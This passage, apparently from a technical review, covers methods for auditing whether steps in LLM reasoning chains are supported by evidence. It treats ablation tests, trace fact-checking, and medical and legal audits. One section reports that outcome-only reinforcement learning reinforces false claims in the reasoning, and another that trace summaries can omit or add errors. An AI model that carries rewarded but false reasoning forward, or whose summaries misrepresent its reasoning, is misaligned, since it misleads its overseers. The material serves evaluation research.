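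Removing the error categories from the instructions lowered step F1 from 77.5 to 68.8 for Gemma-4-31B and from 74.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen's score fell by 2.6 points on multi-hop questions and 9.2 on exam questions. The categories probably help the model find errors it would otherwise miss. For example, a checker that only compares facts with passages may accept a step that falsely claims information is missing. But the annotators had learned the same categories, so part of the gain may come from giving the checker the definitions used to produce the correct labels.

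Pham and colleagues also compared judging all steps in one pass with judging each step in a separate call, where the checker sees the earlier steps but not later ones. Separate calls lowered Gemma's step F1 to 67.3 but raised Qwen's to 75.6, so an auditor should test both methods on some human-labelled steps.

Judging each step and combining the verdicts works better than asking for a single verdict on the whole chain. Jacovi and colleagues compared the two methods on four models, and combining step verdicts scored higher for all of them. It raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM 2 and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3.

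A single quality score can also hide unsupported claims. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate whole chains from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (defined as internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality. The first three ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.90 to 0.98) but much less with factuality (0.35 to 0.61), which covers grounding in the problem's context. A chain rated 5 on the first three and 1 on factuality would still score 75% overall.

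### Testing whether the verdict depends on the passage

A checker can recognise a true step from memory and mark it as supported without finding it in the passage.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that a checker had cited and asked it to judge the claim again. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini initially judged 87% of claims correctly. After the removal it kept about 45% of that accuracy, although ideally it would have answered that there was not enough information.

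The text left after the cited sentences were removed often still contained evidence, so Deng and colleagues' conclusion that such models rely more on memory than on the evidence is too strong. GPT-4o-mini had cited only 70% of the sentences that annotators considered relevant, so about 30% were still there when it judged the claims again. After four rounds of removal, it kept 22% of its original accuracy on FEVER but only 1% on a set of scientific claims. Memory probably matters more for well-known subjects, though by the fourth round there may have been little text left to cite.

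Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, avoided most of this problem by giving the checker only passages written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of 300 claims (14%), and one with 27 billion on 21 (7%). Most of these verdicts matched the correct label, so the checkers were probably using memory. These rates are much lower than GPT-4o-mini's on FEVER, but high enough to affect an audit.

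Training can make the problem worse. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on claims with their evidence present, it kept 89% of its accuracy on FEVER after the first removal. Adding training examples with the evidence removed reduced that to less than 1% and barely changed the model's initial accuracy.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, apply a similar test to each step of a reasoning chain, as part of a study of why models fail to use information in their prompts:

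1. The model writes a list of claims, each with the passages it cites and, optionally, its confidence o.
2. A separate checker labels each claim as entailed, contradicted, not in the context or unverifiable. The program also records p₁, the probability that the checker gives to "entailed".
3. The program replaces the text of the cited passages with the word "REDACTED", but keeps their labels and layout.
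4. The checker judges the claim again, which gives a second probability, p₀.

If the checker's probability of accepting a step is high with the passage (p₁) and low without it (p₀), the verdict depended on the passage. If both are high, the checker would have accepted the step anyway. A plain support check can't distinguish these cases because it measures only p₁.

Karim and colleagues combine the numbers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another:

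KL(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Required bits = KL(o ‖ p₀)

Observed bits = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)

A step fails if the observed bits are fewer than the required bits. The table applies this to three invented steps, each with a confidence of 0.75.

| Step | p₁ | p₀ | Required bits | Observed bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure fact that the passage states | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 2.88 | Pass |
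| A famous fact that the passage states | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.02 | Fail |
| A claim that the passage contradicts | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.61 | Pass |

The third step passes because the divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. The passage made the checker much less confident in the claim, and the formula counts this drop as evidence, so an auditor must also require a verdict of "entailed".

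The formula has another weakness. If o and p₁ are both higher than p₀, the observed bits reach the required bits exactly when p₁ is at least o, whatever p₀ is. Karim and colleagues expect a lower p₀ to make the test stricter, but in this case it raises both the observed and the required bits without changing the result. Blanking the passage therefore adds nothing to checking whether p₁ is at least o.

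This seems to describe most of their results. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, they used a fixed target of 0.75 in place of o. Answers that passed were correct 83.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the rest. But without evidence, the checker's average probability was only 0.036, so at most 5% of the answers could have had a p₀ of 0.75 or more. The higher accuracy therefore mostly shows that answers are more often right when the checker gives a high probability with the evidence. The comparison also covers only answers, so it doesn't show whether the test improves verdicts on individual steps.

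It is simpler to report p₁ and p₀ separately and set a limit for each, such as at least 0.75 with the passage and at most 0.25 without it. If a step exceeds the second limit, the passage may still support it by clearly stating the famous fact. But the checker's verdict is poor evidence of this, so a person should compare the step with the passage.

The placeholder "REDACTED" can also influence the result because it shows the checker that something is missing, which may lower p₀ even if the checker had relied on memory. Karim and colleagues therefore also tried deleting the passage, masking it with text of the same length, and removing all the evidence. Between 22.8% and 29.3% of answers passed, depending on the method, and 21.1% passed under all four.

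A step counts as supported if the checker can confirm it from the supplied passage, even if the model did not rely on that passage when it wrote the step. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect genuine reliance on the cited document.

When a conclusion combines several passages, the auditor should first blank all the cited passages together. Blanking them one at a time then shows which ones the verdict depends on. If Justin's and Jaxon's passages are both necessary, blanking either should lower the probability that they have the same father. If a third passage also describes them as brothers, the probability may stay high with both passages blanked, even though the cited passages fully support the step.

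## Checking the facts in a thinking trace when no source was supplied

In GRACE, the models answered from documents in the prompt, so a checker could read everything that might support a step. When a reasoning model works from memory, the checker has to search for evidence. If the search finds nothing, the claim may be false, nobody may have published it online, or the query may have been poor.

Many steps in thinking traces contain nothing that can be verified. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 (58%) contained something a checker could verify.

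### From a trace to verdicts

Suppose someone asks a model when the novelist Ada Lindqvist published her first novel. Lindqvist, the trace and the search results below are invented.

"The user wants the year of Ada Lindqvist's first novel. She was born in Uppsala in 1931 and worked as a librarian. She married the painter Nils Berg. Let me think about her early books. *The Salt Road* won a regional prize, and a Stockholm firm published it. I think it came out in 1962, and it was her first novel."

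The first stage is to extract the facts from the trace, leaving out sentences that interpret the question ("The user wants...") or plan the answer ("Let me think..."). The extraction prompt in *Thinking to Recall* also excludes steps in a reasoning process. It gives "The year is 2001" as another example of what to exclude, presumably because it doesn't identify what happened that year.

Extracting claims from a trace can turn a guess into an assertion, and models sometimes do this too. A participant in Chen and colleagues' user study examined a trace about a 1977 baseball season in which DeepSeek-R1 first marked some statistics as uncertain and later treated them as settled. An auditor who records the hedges can report guesses separately from assertions.

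The next stage is to search for evidence. The checker in *MedSNIP* (2026), which verifies medical answers rather than traces, searches the web and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. If the evidence is insufficient, it writes a new query and searches again, for up to five rounds. *MedSNIP* tests the checker with the claim alone and with the original question and answer added. In the second case, the checker may use the answer to work out what the claim refers to, but not as evidence that the claim is true. The same rule makes sense for traces, because otherwise a trace that repeats a false claim would seem to confirm it.

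Searching the web for every claim is expensive. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-5.1-mini to label each sentence of a trace as hallucinated, not hallucinated or containing no factual information. It omitted web search for trivia questions because of the cost, so the model judged those traces from memory, as in CREATE. An auditor with a small budget would do better to search for a random sample of the claims.

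Finally, the checker compares each fact with what the search found:

| Fact | Search result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was born in Uppsala | Two biographies agree | Supported |
| She was born in 1931 | Both biographies give 1933 | Contradicted |
| She worked as a librarian | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| She married Nils Berg | Nothing relevant | No evidence found |
| *The Salt Road* won a regional prize | Nothing relevant | No evidence found |
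| A Stockholm firm published it | A library catalogue agrees | Supported |
| It came out in 1962 | One page gives 1962, another 1963 | Conflicting |
| It was her first novel | The obituary agrees | Supported |

### What missing evidence does to the ratio

The same eight verdicts give very different ratios:

| Rule | Supported facts / facts counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count missing and conflicting evidence as unsupported | 4/8 | 50% |
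| Leave out facts without evidence | 4/6 | 67% |
| Leave out facts with missing or conflicting evidence | 4/5 | 80% |

The first rule follows most directly from the definition of a supported step. But the search contradicted only one of the eight facts, and a reader could easily take the rule's 50% to mean that half of them are false.

Counting claims without evidence as unsupported penalises a model that recalls true but obscure facts, while leaving those claims out rewards a model for inventing details that nobody can check. An auditor can avoid choosing a rule by publishing each count, which here means four claims supported, one contradicted, one with conflicting evidence and two without evidence.

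The count of facts without evidence also depends on how thoroughly the checker searched. If two more rounds of searching found a marriage record and a list of prizewinners, the first ratio would rise from 50% to 75% without any change to the trace. The report therefore needs to state which search engine the checker used, when it searched, how many queries it could make and how many pages it read.

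### Wrong facts and wrong answers

*Thinking to Recall* reports the largest of these audits. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks simple questions such as who wrote a particular book. They sampled Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 times on each question, giving 200,000 responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the facts from the traces, and Gemini-2.5-Flash checked each fact in a separate call with web search.

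The checker could label a fact correct, incorrect, impossible to understand without context, or unknown. It was supposed to answer "incorrect" when it found no evidence ("If you fail to find evidence then conclude that it is incorrect") and "unknown" when the evidence was inconclusive. The difference between these two cases is small, and the checker had to decide which applied.

After discarding traces with no facts or with facts that the checker could not settle, the researchers compared the remaining traces:

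| Traces | Correct answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one fact incorrect | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The paper doesn't report the share of facts that were wrong, but its other results allow a rough estimate of how many traces contained a wrong fact. Among all traces that recalled facts, the expected accuracy was 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Combining traces with and without an error would produce these averages if about three quarters of the traces on SimpleQA-Verified, and a third on EntityQuestions, contained one. The estimate is loose because the averages cover slightly different sets of traces and weight the questions differently.

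The share of wrong facts would be much lower than the share of traces with an error. If each trace had ten facts and errors were independent, about three quarters of traces would contain an error even if only 13% of facts were wrong. SimpleQA-Verified's questions are also deliberately difficult, so neither figure applies to everyday use.

Part of the gap in correct answers must come from the questions, since a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. To control for this, the researchers compared traces with and without factual errors on the same question. They plotted the accuracy of traces with errors against the accuracy of traces without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that traces with factual errors more often end in wrong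 answers, even when the question is the same.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the points rest on as few as ten traces of each kind, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference. The average difference within questions would be more informative, and another of their results gives an idea of its size. Keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Every question has the same weight before and after the selection, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

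Combined with the estimated shares of traces with errors, these gains imply an average gap within questions of about 1.5 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 4 points on EntityQuestions, compared with 15 and 39 points in the table. Wrong facts in a trace are therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but this seems to be mostly because both are common on hard questions.

The checker may also have widened the gap in the table. If it marked true facts about obscure subjects as incorrect because it found no evidence for them, it would have done so more often in traces with wrong answers, since answers about obscure subjects are more often wrong.

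The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand, ten "correct" and ten "incorrect", and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but a checker that was wrong about a quarter of the facts it called incorrect would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The same model wrote the traces and checked them. Search should reduce the risk that it confirms its own mistakes, but only if it bases its verdicts on the search results.

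### Flagging every claim without clear evidence

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to help people find errors in long traces. It classifies the sentences of a trace, sets aside those with nothing to check, and identifies the earlier sentences that each remaining one depends on. A fact-checking program then searches the web for evidence, while a logic solver tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

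The tool flags a claim as a factual error if the evidence for it is missing or conflicting. In the invented trace, it would flag four of the eight facts, although the search results contradicted only one. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to maximise recall, the share of real errors that the tool catches. They reason that a user can dismiss a false alarm by reading the evidence, but would have to search the whole trace to find an error the tool missed.

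They tested the tool on the 13 traces, taken from the DeltaBench benchmark, after human annotators had labelled every checkable sentence. On average, the tool caught 80.1% of the errors, and 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were real errors. At these rates, a set of traces with 100 errors would produce about 260 flags, about 80 of them correct. If 10% of the sentences in a trace were wrong, the tool would flag about 26% of them all. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, using a prompt from an earlier benchmark, caught fewer errors (65.8%) but would produce only about 150 flags for the same 100 errors.

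These results combine factual errors with logical ones, so they don't show how much of the overcounting comes from the rule about missing evidence. The logic solver also fails a step for any small leap or unstated assumption.

Another cause of false alarms is that when the tool flags a sentence, it can also flag later sentences that depend on it. These inherited flags made up 44.48% of all false alarms. In one trace, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The tool found a similar but different claim in its search and treated it as a refutation, which led to a run of 18 flagged steps.

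In another trace, the published scores imply that the annotators found seven errors in 154 checkable sentences, while the tool flagged about 130. The share of error-free sentences would be 95% according to the annotators and roughly 15% according to the tool.

For an audit, it would be better to judge each step on its own evidence and record separately whether it depends on a flagged step. The tool's flags can still save time by giving a reviewer a list of candidates to check. But the reviewer should also check some sentences that passed, because the tool misses about a fifth of the errors.

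### Audits in medicine and law

Specialist fields have better sources than the open web, but more of their claims need expert judgement. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,453 patient cases from published case reports and had five models recommend tests, make diagnoses and plan treatments.

GPT-4o sorted each reasoning step into one of four types. It set aside steps that only restated the patient's record, repeated an earlier conclusion or contributed nothing to the answer. For each remaining step, it wrote search terms, read the top three web pages and decided whether the step was correct. The factuality score is the share of these steps that it judged correct.

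The table shows diagnosis scores. In the first column, the models could ask for test results only once, and in the other two they received all the results.

| Model | Factuality, limited results | Factuality, all results | Correct diagnoses, all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.15% | 94.94% | 83.91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 87.17% | 98.23% | 86.83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.15% | 95.03% | 89.76% |
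| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.14% | 84.02% | 85.06% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 88.62% | 96.84% | 84.43% |

For four of the five models, factuality was 8 to 12 points lower when they had less information. Qiu and colleagues suggest that missing test results make models more likely to invent facts.

A model can get its facts right and still make poor decisions. In treatment planning, 96.96% of Gemini's reasoning steps were factually correct, but only 25.66% of its plans were correct. Part of this difference arises because a case report records only one treatment, when several may be reasonable.

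The factuality scores probably overstate support from external sources. GPT-4o's instructions were to use its own medical knowledge as well as the search results, so it could approve a step without finding evidence for it. The score also omits steps that only restate the record, so a misquoted test result might never be fact-checked. Human evaluators agreed with 99 of 100 sampled factuality verdicts, but if only about five of those steps were wrong, the one disagreement could mean GPT-4o missed a fifth of the errors.

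*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) used a stricter audit and found much lower figures. GPT-4o split each response into steps, extracted the medical knowledge in each step and turned it into a query. It then retrieved passages from medical textbooks and judged whether the step was consistent with them. The share of consistent steps is called the Knowledge Index. Four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had trained on medical data, averaged between 54% and 64% on this index across five sets of medical questions.

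These models were much smaller than Gemini, but their steps were also checked against a narrower source by a checker with only two verdicts, so the results don't show that they made ten times as many errors. The checker could easily count a true step as inconsistent if the textbooks didn't cover it, whereas GPT-4o in the audit by Qiu and colleagues could search again or rely on its own knowledge.

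The researchers also report a correlation of 0.998 between the average Knowledge Index and the accuracy of the answers. But their main results cover only those four versions, and the two based on a model previously trained mainly on mathematics and code did worse on both measures. With so few versions, almost anything that distinguished the better pair from the worse one would correlate strongly with accuracy.

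An auditor of legal reasoning has to check claims about the facts of the case, which the question supplies, and claims about the legal rules. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) classifies a fact that is inconsistent with the scenario as an error of fact, and a misread or incompletely applied rule as an error of law. An automatic evaluator applied this taxonomy to 875 chains with about 4,844 steps. It correctly passed between 86% and 94% of the premises that human evaluators had found free of errors, and wrongly flagged the other 6% to 14%.

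The models in the two medical audits date from 2024 and early 2025. Their scores are useful for comparing methods, but are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 write unsupported steps.

### Hidden and summarised traces

An outside auditor often can't see the thinking trace of a leading model at all. Chen and colleagues list what seven providers showed in March 2026, both in their apps and through the interfaces (APIs) that developers use:

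| Provider | Developers saw | App users saw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google | Summary | Summary |
| xAI | Nothing | Summary |
| Anthropic | Full trace | Summary |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

The examples cover one or two models from each provider, and a provider's policy may differ for its other models or have changed since. An auditor should check the provider's current documentation before describing any text as the full trace.

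Chen and colleagues point out that their tool also works on summaries, though in less detail. But the result then measures support for the summary, not the trace. A summary of the Lindqvist trace might read, "Reviewed the author's life and early books, and identified *The Salt Road* (1962) as the first novel." It contains two facts, one supported and one with conflicting evidence. It omits the false birth year, both facts without evidence, and the hedge about 1962. A summary can also introduce a mistake that wasn't in the trace. Its ratio could therefore be higher or lower than the trace's, and nobody can tell which without access to the trace.

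The alternative is to ask the model to explain its reasoning in the answer. Qiu and colleagues did this with all five models so that they could compare them on the same basis. Because DeepSeek-R1 also shows its thinking trace, they could score it both ways:

| Task | Factuality, reasoning in the answer | Factuality, thinking trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending tests | 96.79% | 95.38% |
| Diagnosis, limited results | 87.15% | 85.90% |
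| Diagnosis, all results | 95.03% | 96.31% |

The scores differ by less than 1.5 points, and neither version is consistently better, but the content differs more. In diagnosis with all results, the trace covered 90.79% of the reasoning steps in the original case reports, while the explanation in the answer covered 78.27%. About 10% of the steps in the trace were repetitive, irrelevant or copied from the record, compared with 3% in the explanation.

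For DeepSeek-R1 on these tasks, the written explanation was a good guide to the share of correct steps in the trace. Other models would need the same comparison to show whether this is generally true, and only the provider can make it when the trace is hidden. The audit of Gemini in *Thinking to Recall* seems to have used access to the full traces. The researchers, most of them at Google, replaced the model's traces with other text in some experiments, which they could hardly have done with summaries alone.

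## How invalid and malformed steps arise

A checker can identify a faulty step without showing what caused it. If a model writes that JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, it may never have learned his birthplace, an earlier step may have led to the error, or it may have failed to use a passage in the prompt that gives his birthplace as Mobile. Each cause needs a different remedy. To tell them apart, an auditor can change one thing, such as the format of the prompt or the position of the evidence, and run the model again. Models' outputs are usually partly random, so each version needs several runs.

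### Malformed output

The causes of malformed output are usually easier to find:

| Symptom | Test | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A missing arrow or bracket | See where the raw text ends | If it stops partway through a triple, the model reached its output limit. If the path is complete, it made a formatting slip |
| Several relations in one step | Split the step into single claims and check each one | If they all pass, the step was only too long for the checker |
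| Prose instead of a path | Ask for the same format on easy questions | If the model writes prose there too, the prompt is probably unclear. If not, it may not know a path |
| A wrong or meaningless entity code | Replace the codes in the prompt with names | If the errors disappear, the model could not interpret the codes |

Entity codes are a particular problem in Freebase. One of the graph excerpts that Nguyen and colleagues publish contains this triple:

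m.03gyl → location.country.languages_spoken → m.02dhwl

The relation shows that a country has a language, but the codes don't show which country or which language. If a model gets one character of a code wrong, the code may refer to a different entity or to nothing.

*On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (Lo and Lim, 2023) measured format errors separately from one kind of invalid step. Lo and Lim gave three OpenAI models news articles that mentioned two entities and asked for a path between the entities in DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. They counted a path as ill-formatted if entities and relations did not alternate, if a name did not follow DBpedia's format, or if the model wrote several separate triples instead of one path. They counted a relation as invalid if it linked the wrong types of entities.

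| Model and prompt | Ill-formatted paths | Invalid relations |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, one prompt | 46% | 34% |
| text-davinci-003, task split into three prompts | 35% | 30% |
| ChatGPT, one prompt | 15% | 31% |
| ChatGPT, told to think step by step | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 10% | 18% |

With one prompt, ChatGPT produced a third as many ill-formatted paths as text-davinci-003, but almost as many invalid relations. A model can therefore learn to follow a format without learning the graph's rules, so it is better to report the two failures separately. Sui and colleagues combined them in their figure of 33% for RoG. The prompt also mattered. When Lo and Lim asked for a "contextual path" without explaining the term, 62% of the paths were ill-formatted.

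### Invalid output

Lo and Lim divided the invalid triples into two categories. Content hallucinations are relations that don't exist or aren't factual, such as Kate Winslet → spouse → Jamie Foxx. Ontology hallucinations break the graph's rules about which types of entities a relation can link, such as Reading, Berkshire → location → Jamie Foxx. In DBpedia, a location has to be a place, and Foxx is a person. A program can reject this triple by checking Foxx's entity type, but it needs other facts to reject the spouse triple, because Winslet and Foxx are both people.

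The models in this study are long obsolete, but the distinction is still useful for choosing a check. It doesn't identify the cause of a failure, since triples in the same category can fail for different reasons.

A step may name a relation that the graph lacks because the model used a synonym. Lo and Lim removed the relation from each of 100 DBpedia triples and asked models to restore it. GPT-4 was right 48.6% of the time when it had to use DBpedia's exact label, but 90.2% of the time when any factually correct relation counted. For example, "bornIn" would count only under the looser test, because DBpedia's label is "birthPlace". An auditor can look up which relations the graph has between the same two entities. If one of them means the same thing, giving the model a list of permitted labels should fix the problem. Otherwise, the model may have invented the fact.

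**A real relation between the wrong entities.** The claim may be false, or the graph may be incomplete. Asked about Tim Burton's education, all three models named the California Institute of the Arts. He did study there, but the reference triple lists Burbank High School, and DBpedia has no triple for the institute. Only another source can distinguish a gap like this from a false claim. If the claim is false there too but true of someone with a similar name, the model may have confused the two people.

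Some steps use a relation that breaks the type rules, sometimes only because the model has reversed the triple. Swapping the head and the tail fixes "Mobile → place of birth → JaMarcus Russell", but not "Reading → location → Jamie Foxx". Even Lo and Lim's example of a correct path starts with "Quentin Tarantino → director → *Django Unchained*", although DBpedia's relation runs from the film to its director.

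The model may also have misunderstood the relation's name. DBpedia lists the record company Sony Classical as the "label" of the *Tomb Raider* soundtrack, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT gave variations on the album's title. Lo and Lim describe ChatGPT's answer as a non-existent entity, but both models may have read "label" as "name". Asking for the "record label" instead would test this.

A reasoning chain can contain true triples that do not connect. A program can try the triples in every order. If one order gives a valid path, the model produced the necessary facts but arranged them badly. If none does, the program can search the graph for a triple that would fill the gap. Finding one would suggest that the model skipped a step. Ordering seems to be a general weakness of the older models. When Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models could recognise valid paths, accuracy was lower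 on paths with shuffled triples than on the other kinds. They suggest that the models could not capture the structure of the path.

A triple can also pass every lookup but misrepresent the text the model was reading. In one of Lo and Lim's examples, the article describes Tom Hanks as a founder of Playtone, but ChatGPT wrote that he owns it. DBpedia contains both relations. Lo and Lim found that models often chose the more common relation in such cases, and attributed this to knowledge from training. An auditor could test this explanation by removing the article and asking again. If the model writes "owner" just as often, the article probably had little influence.

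### Looking for the cause of a false claim

A well-formed, plausible false claim reveals less about its origin. Researchers have proposed several causes, which should give different results when an auditor asks about the claim again:

| Proposed cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | It is usually wrong when asked the question alone, but right when given a source |
| Earlier steps misled it | It is usually right when asked alone, but wrong when it continues from the same point in the chain |
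| It did not use evidence in the prompt | It gets the answer right when the evidence is next to the question |
| It learned the false claim during training | It repeats the claim when asked alone, but an earlier version of the model does not |

The auditor should start with the first false step, because later ones may only repeat it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes a trace in which the model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then uses the wrong value in later calculations. Those later errors don't need separate explanations. But the first error isn't always easy to find. Two people who independently labelled 48 traces for the survey agreed on its location in 41.

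### Known facts that a model gets wrong in context

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, argue that models often know the facts they misstate. They tested this on 2,500 questions:

1. A small model answers the question with written reasoning.
2. A larger model judges the answer. If it is wrong, the larger model finds the faulty step and classifies it as either a conflict with the context or a factual error.
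3. If the error is factual, the larger model rewrites the fact as a separate question.
4. The small model answers that question without the earlier reasoning. If it is right, the original error is "context-sensitive". If it is wrong again, the error is a knowledge gap.

The table shows the causes a judge assigned to wrong answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Hu and colleagues repeated the classification with another judge to see whether the result depended on the choice of judge.

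| Cause | Qwen3-235B-A22B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitive error | 68% | 59% |
| Conflict with the context | 21% | 29% |
| Knowledge gap | 11% | 12% |

Knowledge gaps are uncommon in every judge's results, but this doesn't establish that the context caused the other factual errors. Suppose a model states a fact correctly 86% of the time, whatever comes before it. It will get the fact wrong in 14% of chains, and if researchers ask about the fact again after those errors, it will answer correctly 86% of the time. They would then classify 86% of the errors as context-sensitive, the same share as in the first judge's results, even though the context had no effect.

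A better test is to ask the model the separate question perhaps 20 times, and also restart the chain 20 times from just before the false step. If the model is right 18 times on the separate question but only 6 times in the chain, the earlier steps are probably causing the error. If it is instead right 17 times in the chain, the original error was probably due to chance.

Hu and colleagues have other evidence that context can cause mistakes. They had a model add irrelevant conditions to maths problems without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.69% to 75.13% on the easiest set, and by about 7 and 8 points on two harder ones. But distraction by irrelevant conditions may have little to do with misremembering a fact such as someone's birthplace. The 2,500 questions came from a dataset that the researchers use for maths training, so many of the "facts" may be calculations.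 They examined only wrong answers, so the results don't cover false steps in chains that reached a correct answer.

### Evidence that a model does not use

A model can also have the correct information in its prompt and fail to use it. GRACE has a category for one form of this, in which a step incorrectly describes information as missing from the references. Karim and colleagues studied the problem with a much simpler task. The prompt assigns the word "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and the model has to give the value of the first key. There are about 50 possible words, so a guess would be right about 2% of the time.

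In one experiment with 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 20% of these questions right. In 64% of its errors it chose another word from the list, and in the rest it wrote something else, which is closer to a formatting failure. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the cases where the model chose the wrong word. The probe identified the correct word in 74% of them, so the model had usually retained the information but did not use it in its answer.

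This explanation fits less well as the filler gets longer. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the word in only 39% of cases, so the model may have lost the information in many of the others, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that repeat irrelevant or wrong assignments, but they report results only for the correct one, so the experiment does not rule out that the repeated format contributed to the improvement.

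In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim and colleagues copied internal activity from successful runs into failed ones. Despite the paper's title, the results don't point to attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, as the source of the failures. Late attention layers tended to restore the correct word, while late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, tended to corrupt it.

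These were mostly artificial tasks for models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and some models did much better. For example, Gemma-2-2B got 99.5% right on the same task with 256 tokens of filler. The experiments show that this kind of failure exists, but they don't measure how often it affects a leading model reading a few passages.

Question answering over knowledge graphs provides more realistic examples. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a system with the same three stages as RoG. The system had generated the reference path in 57.6% of its failures on WebQSP and 51.5% of those on CWQ. The analysis counts any question with an F1 score below 1 as a failure, so some of these cases may be incomplete lists of correct answers.

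*Deliberation on Priors* (2025), which describes another system of this kind, suggests that models answer wrongly despite a correct path because they rely too much on what they learned in training. Another possible explanation is that retrieved paths can be noisy or irrelevant, as *Reasoning on Graphs* notes, and the model may choose the wrong one. For example, the plan "child of → father of" leads from Justin Bieber to Jazmyn as well as Jaxon. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor can give the model only the correct path, with the name at its end replaced by an invented one. If the model still gives its original answer, it is probably relying on memory. If it gives the invented name, it can use the path, and irrelevant paths are a more likely cause of the original error.

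### False claims learned from a model's own output

Models may also learn false claims from their own reasoning. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so when the answer is right, training also reinforces any false claims in the reasoning. In an example from *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and ends with the correct answer, "Mount Everest".

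The researchers trained six models with publicly available weights and extracted false claims from responses with correct answers. They turned each claim h into a multiple-choice question and tested versions of the model saved during training:

m(h) = average recall of h after the claim appeared − recall of h just before

Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Average recall rose by 4.83 percentage points for these claims, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions not used in training. For every model, recall differed by at most 0.18 points between retracted and unretracted claims.

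The effect was stronger for harder questions, and the training method may explain why. It scores each response by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for all responses to the same question, and dividing by their standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the correct response scores 2.65. If seven of the eight are correct, each of those scores only 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a false claim much more strongly when it appears in the only correct response to a hard question than when it appears in one of many correct responses to an easy one.

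The researchers acknowledge that a model that picks a false claim from a list won't necessarily write it unprompted. But training also made the models more likely to generate these claims, and less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was an option. A bigger weakness is that the comparison claims come from different questions, so part of the rise may come from training on a question at all rather than from rewarding the false claim. Comparing claims from rewarded and unrewarded responses to the same question would help separate these effects.

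Depending on the model and dataset, 27% to 55% of sentences in the traces contained a false claim. But the models were fairly small, and a language model identified the false sentences, so the figures may not apply to leading models.

Only someone with access to earlier versions of a model can run the test for this cause. To anyone else, a false claim that the model learned from its own output looks the same as one it learned from a web page. Hu and colleagues' method would classify both as knowledge gaps if the model repeated the claim when asked about it separately.

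### Whether longer reasoning adds false claims

Thinking for longer might do more harm than good if reasoning can mislead a model. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models the same trivia questions with and without a thinking trace. In one example, without a trace, the model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. When it wrote out its reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom".

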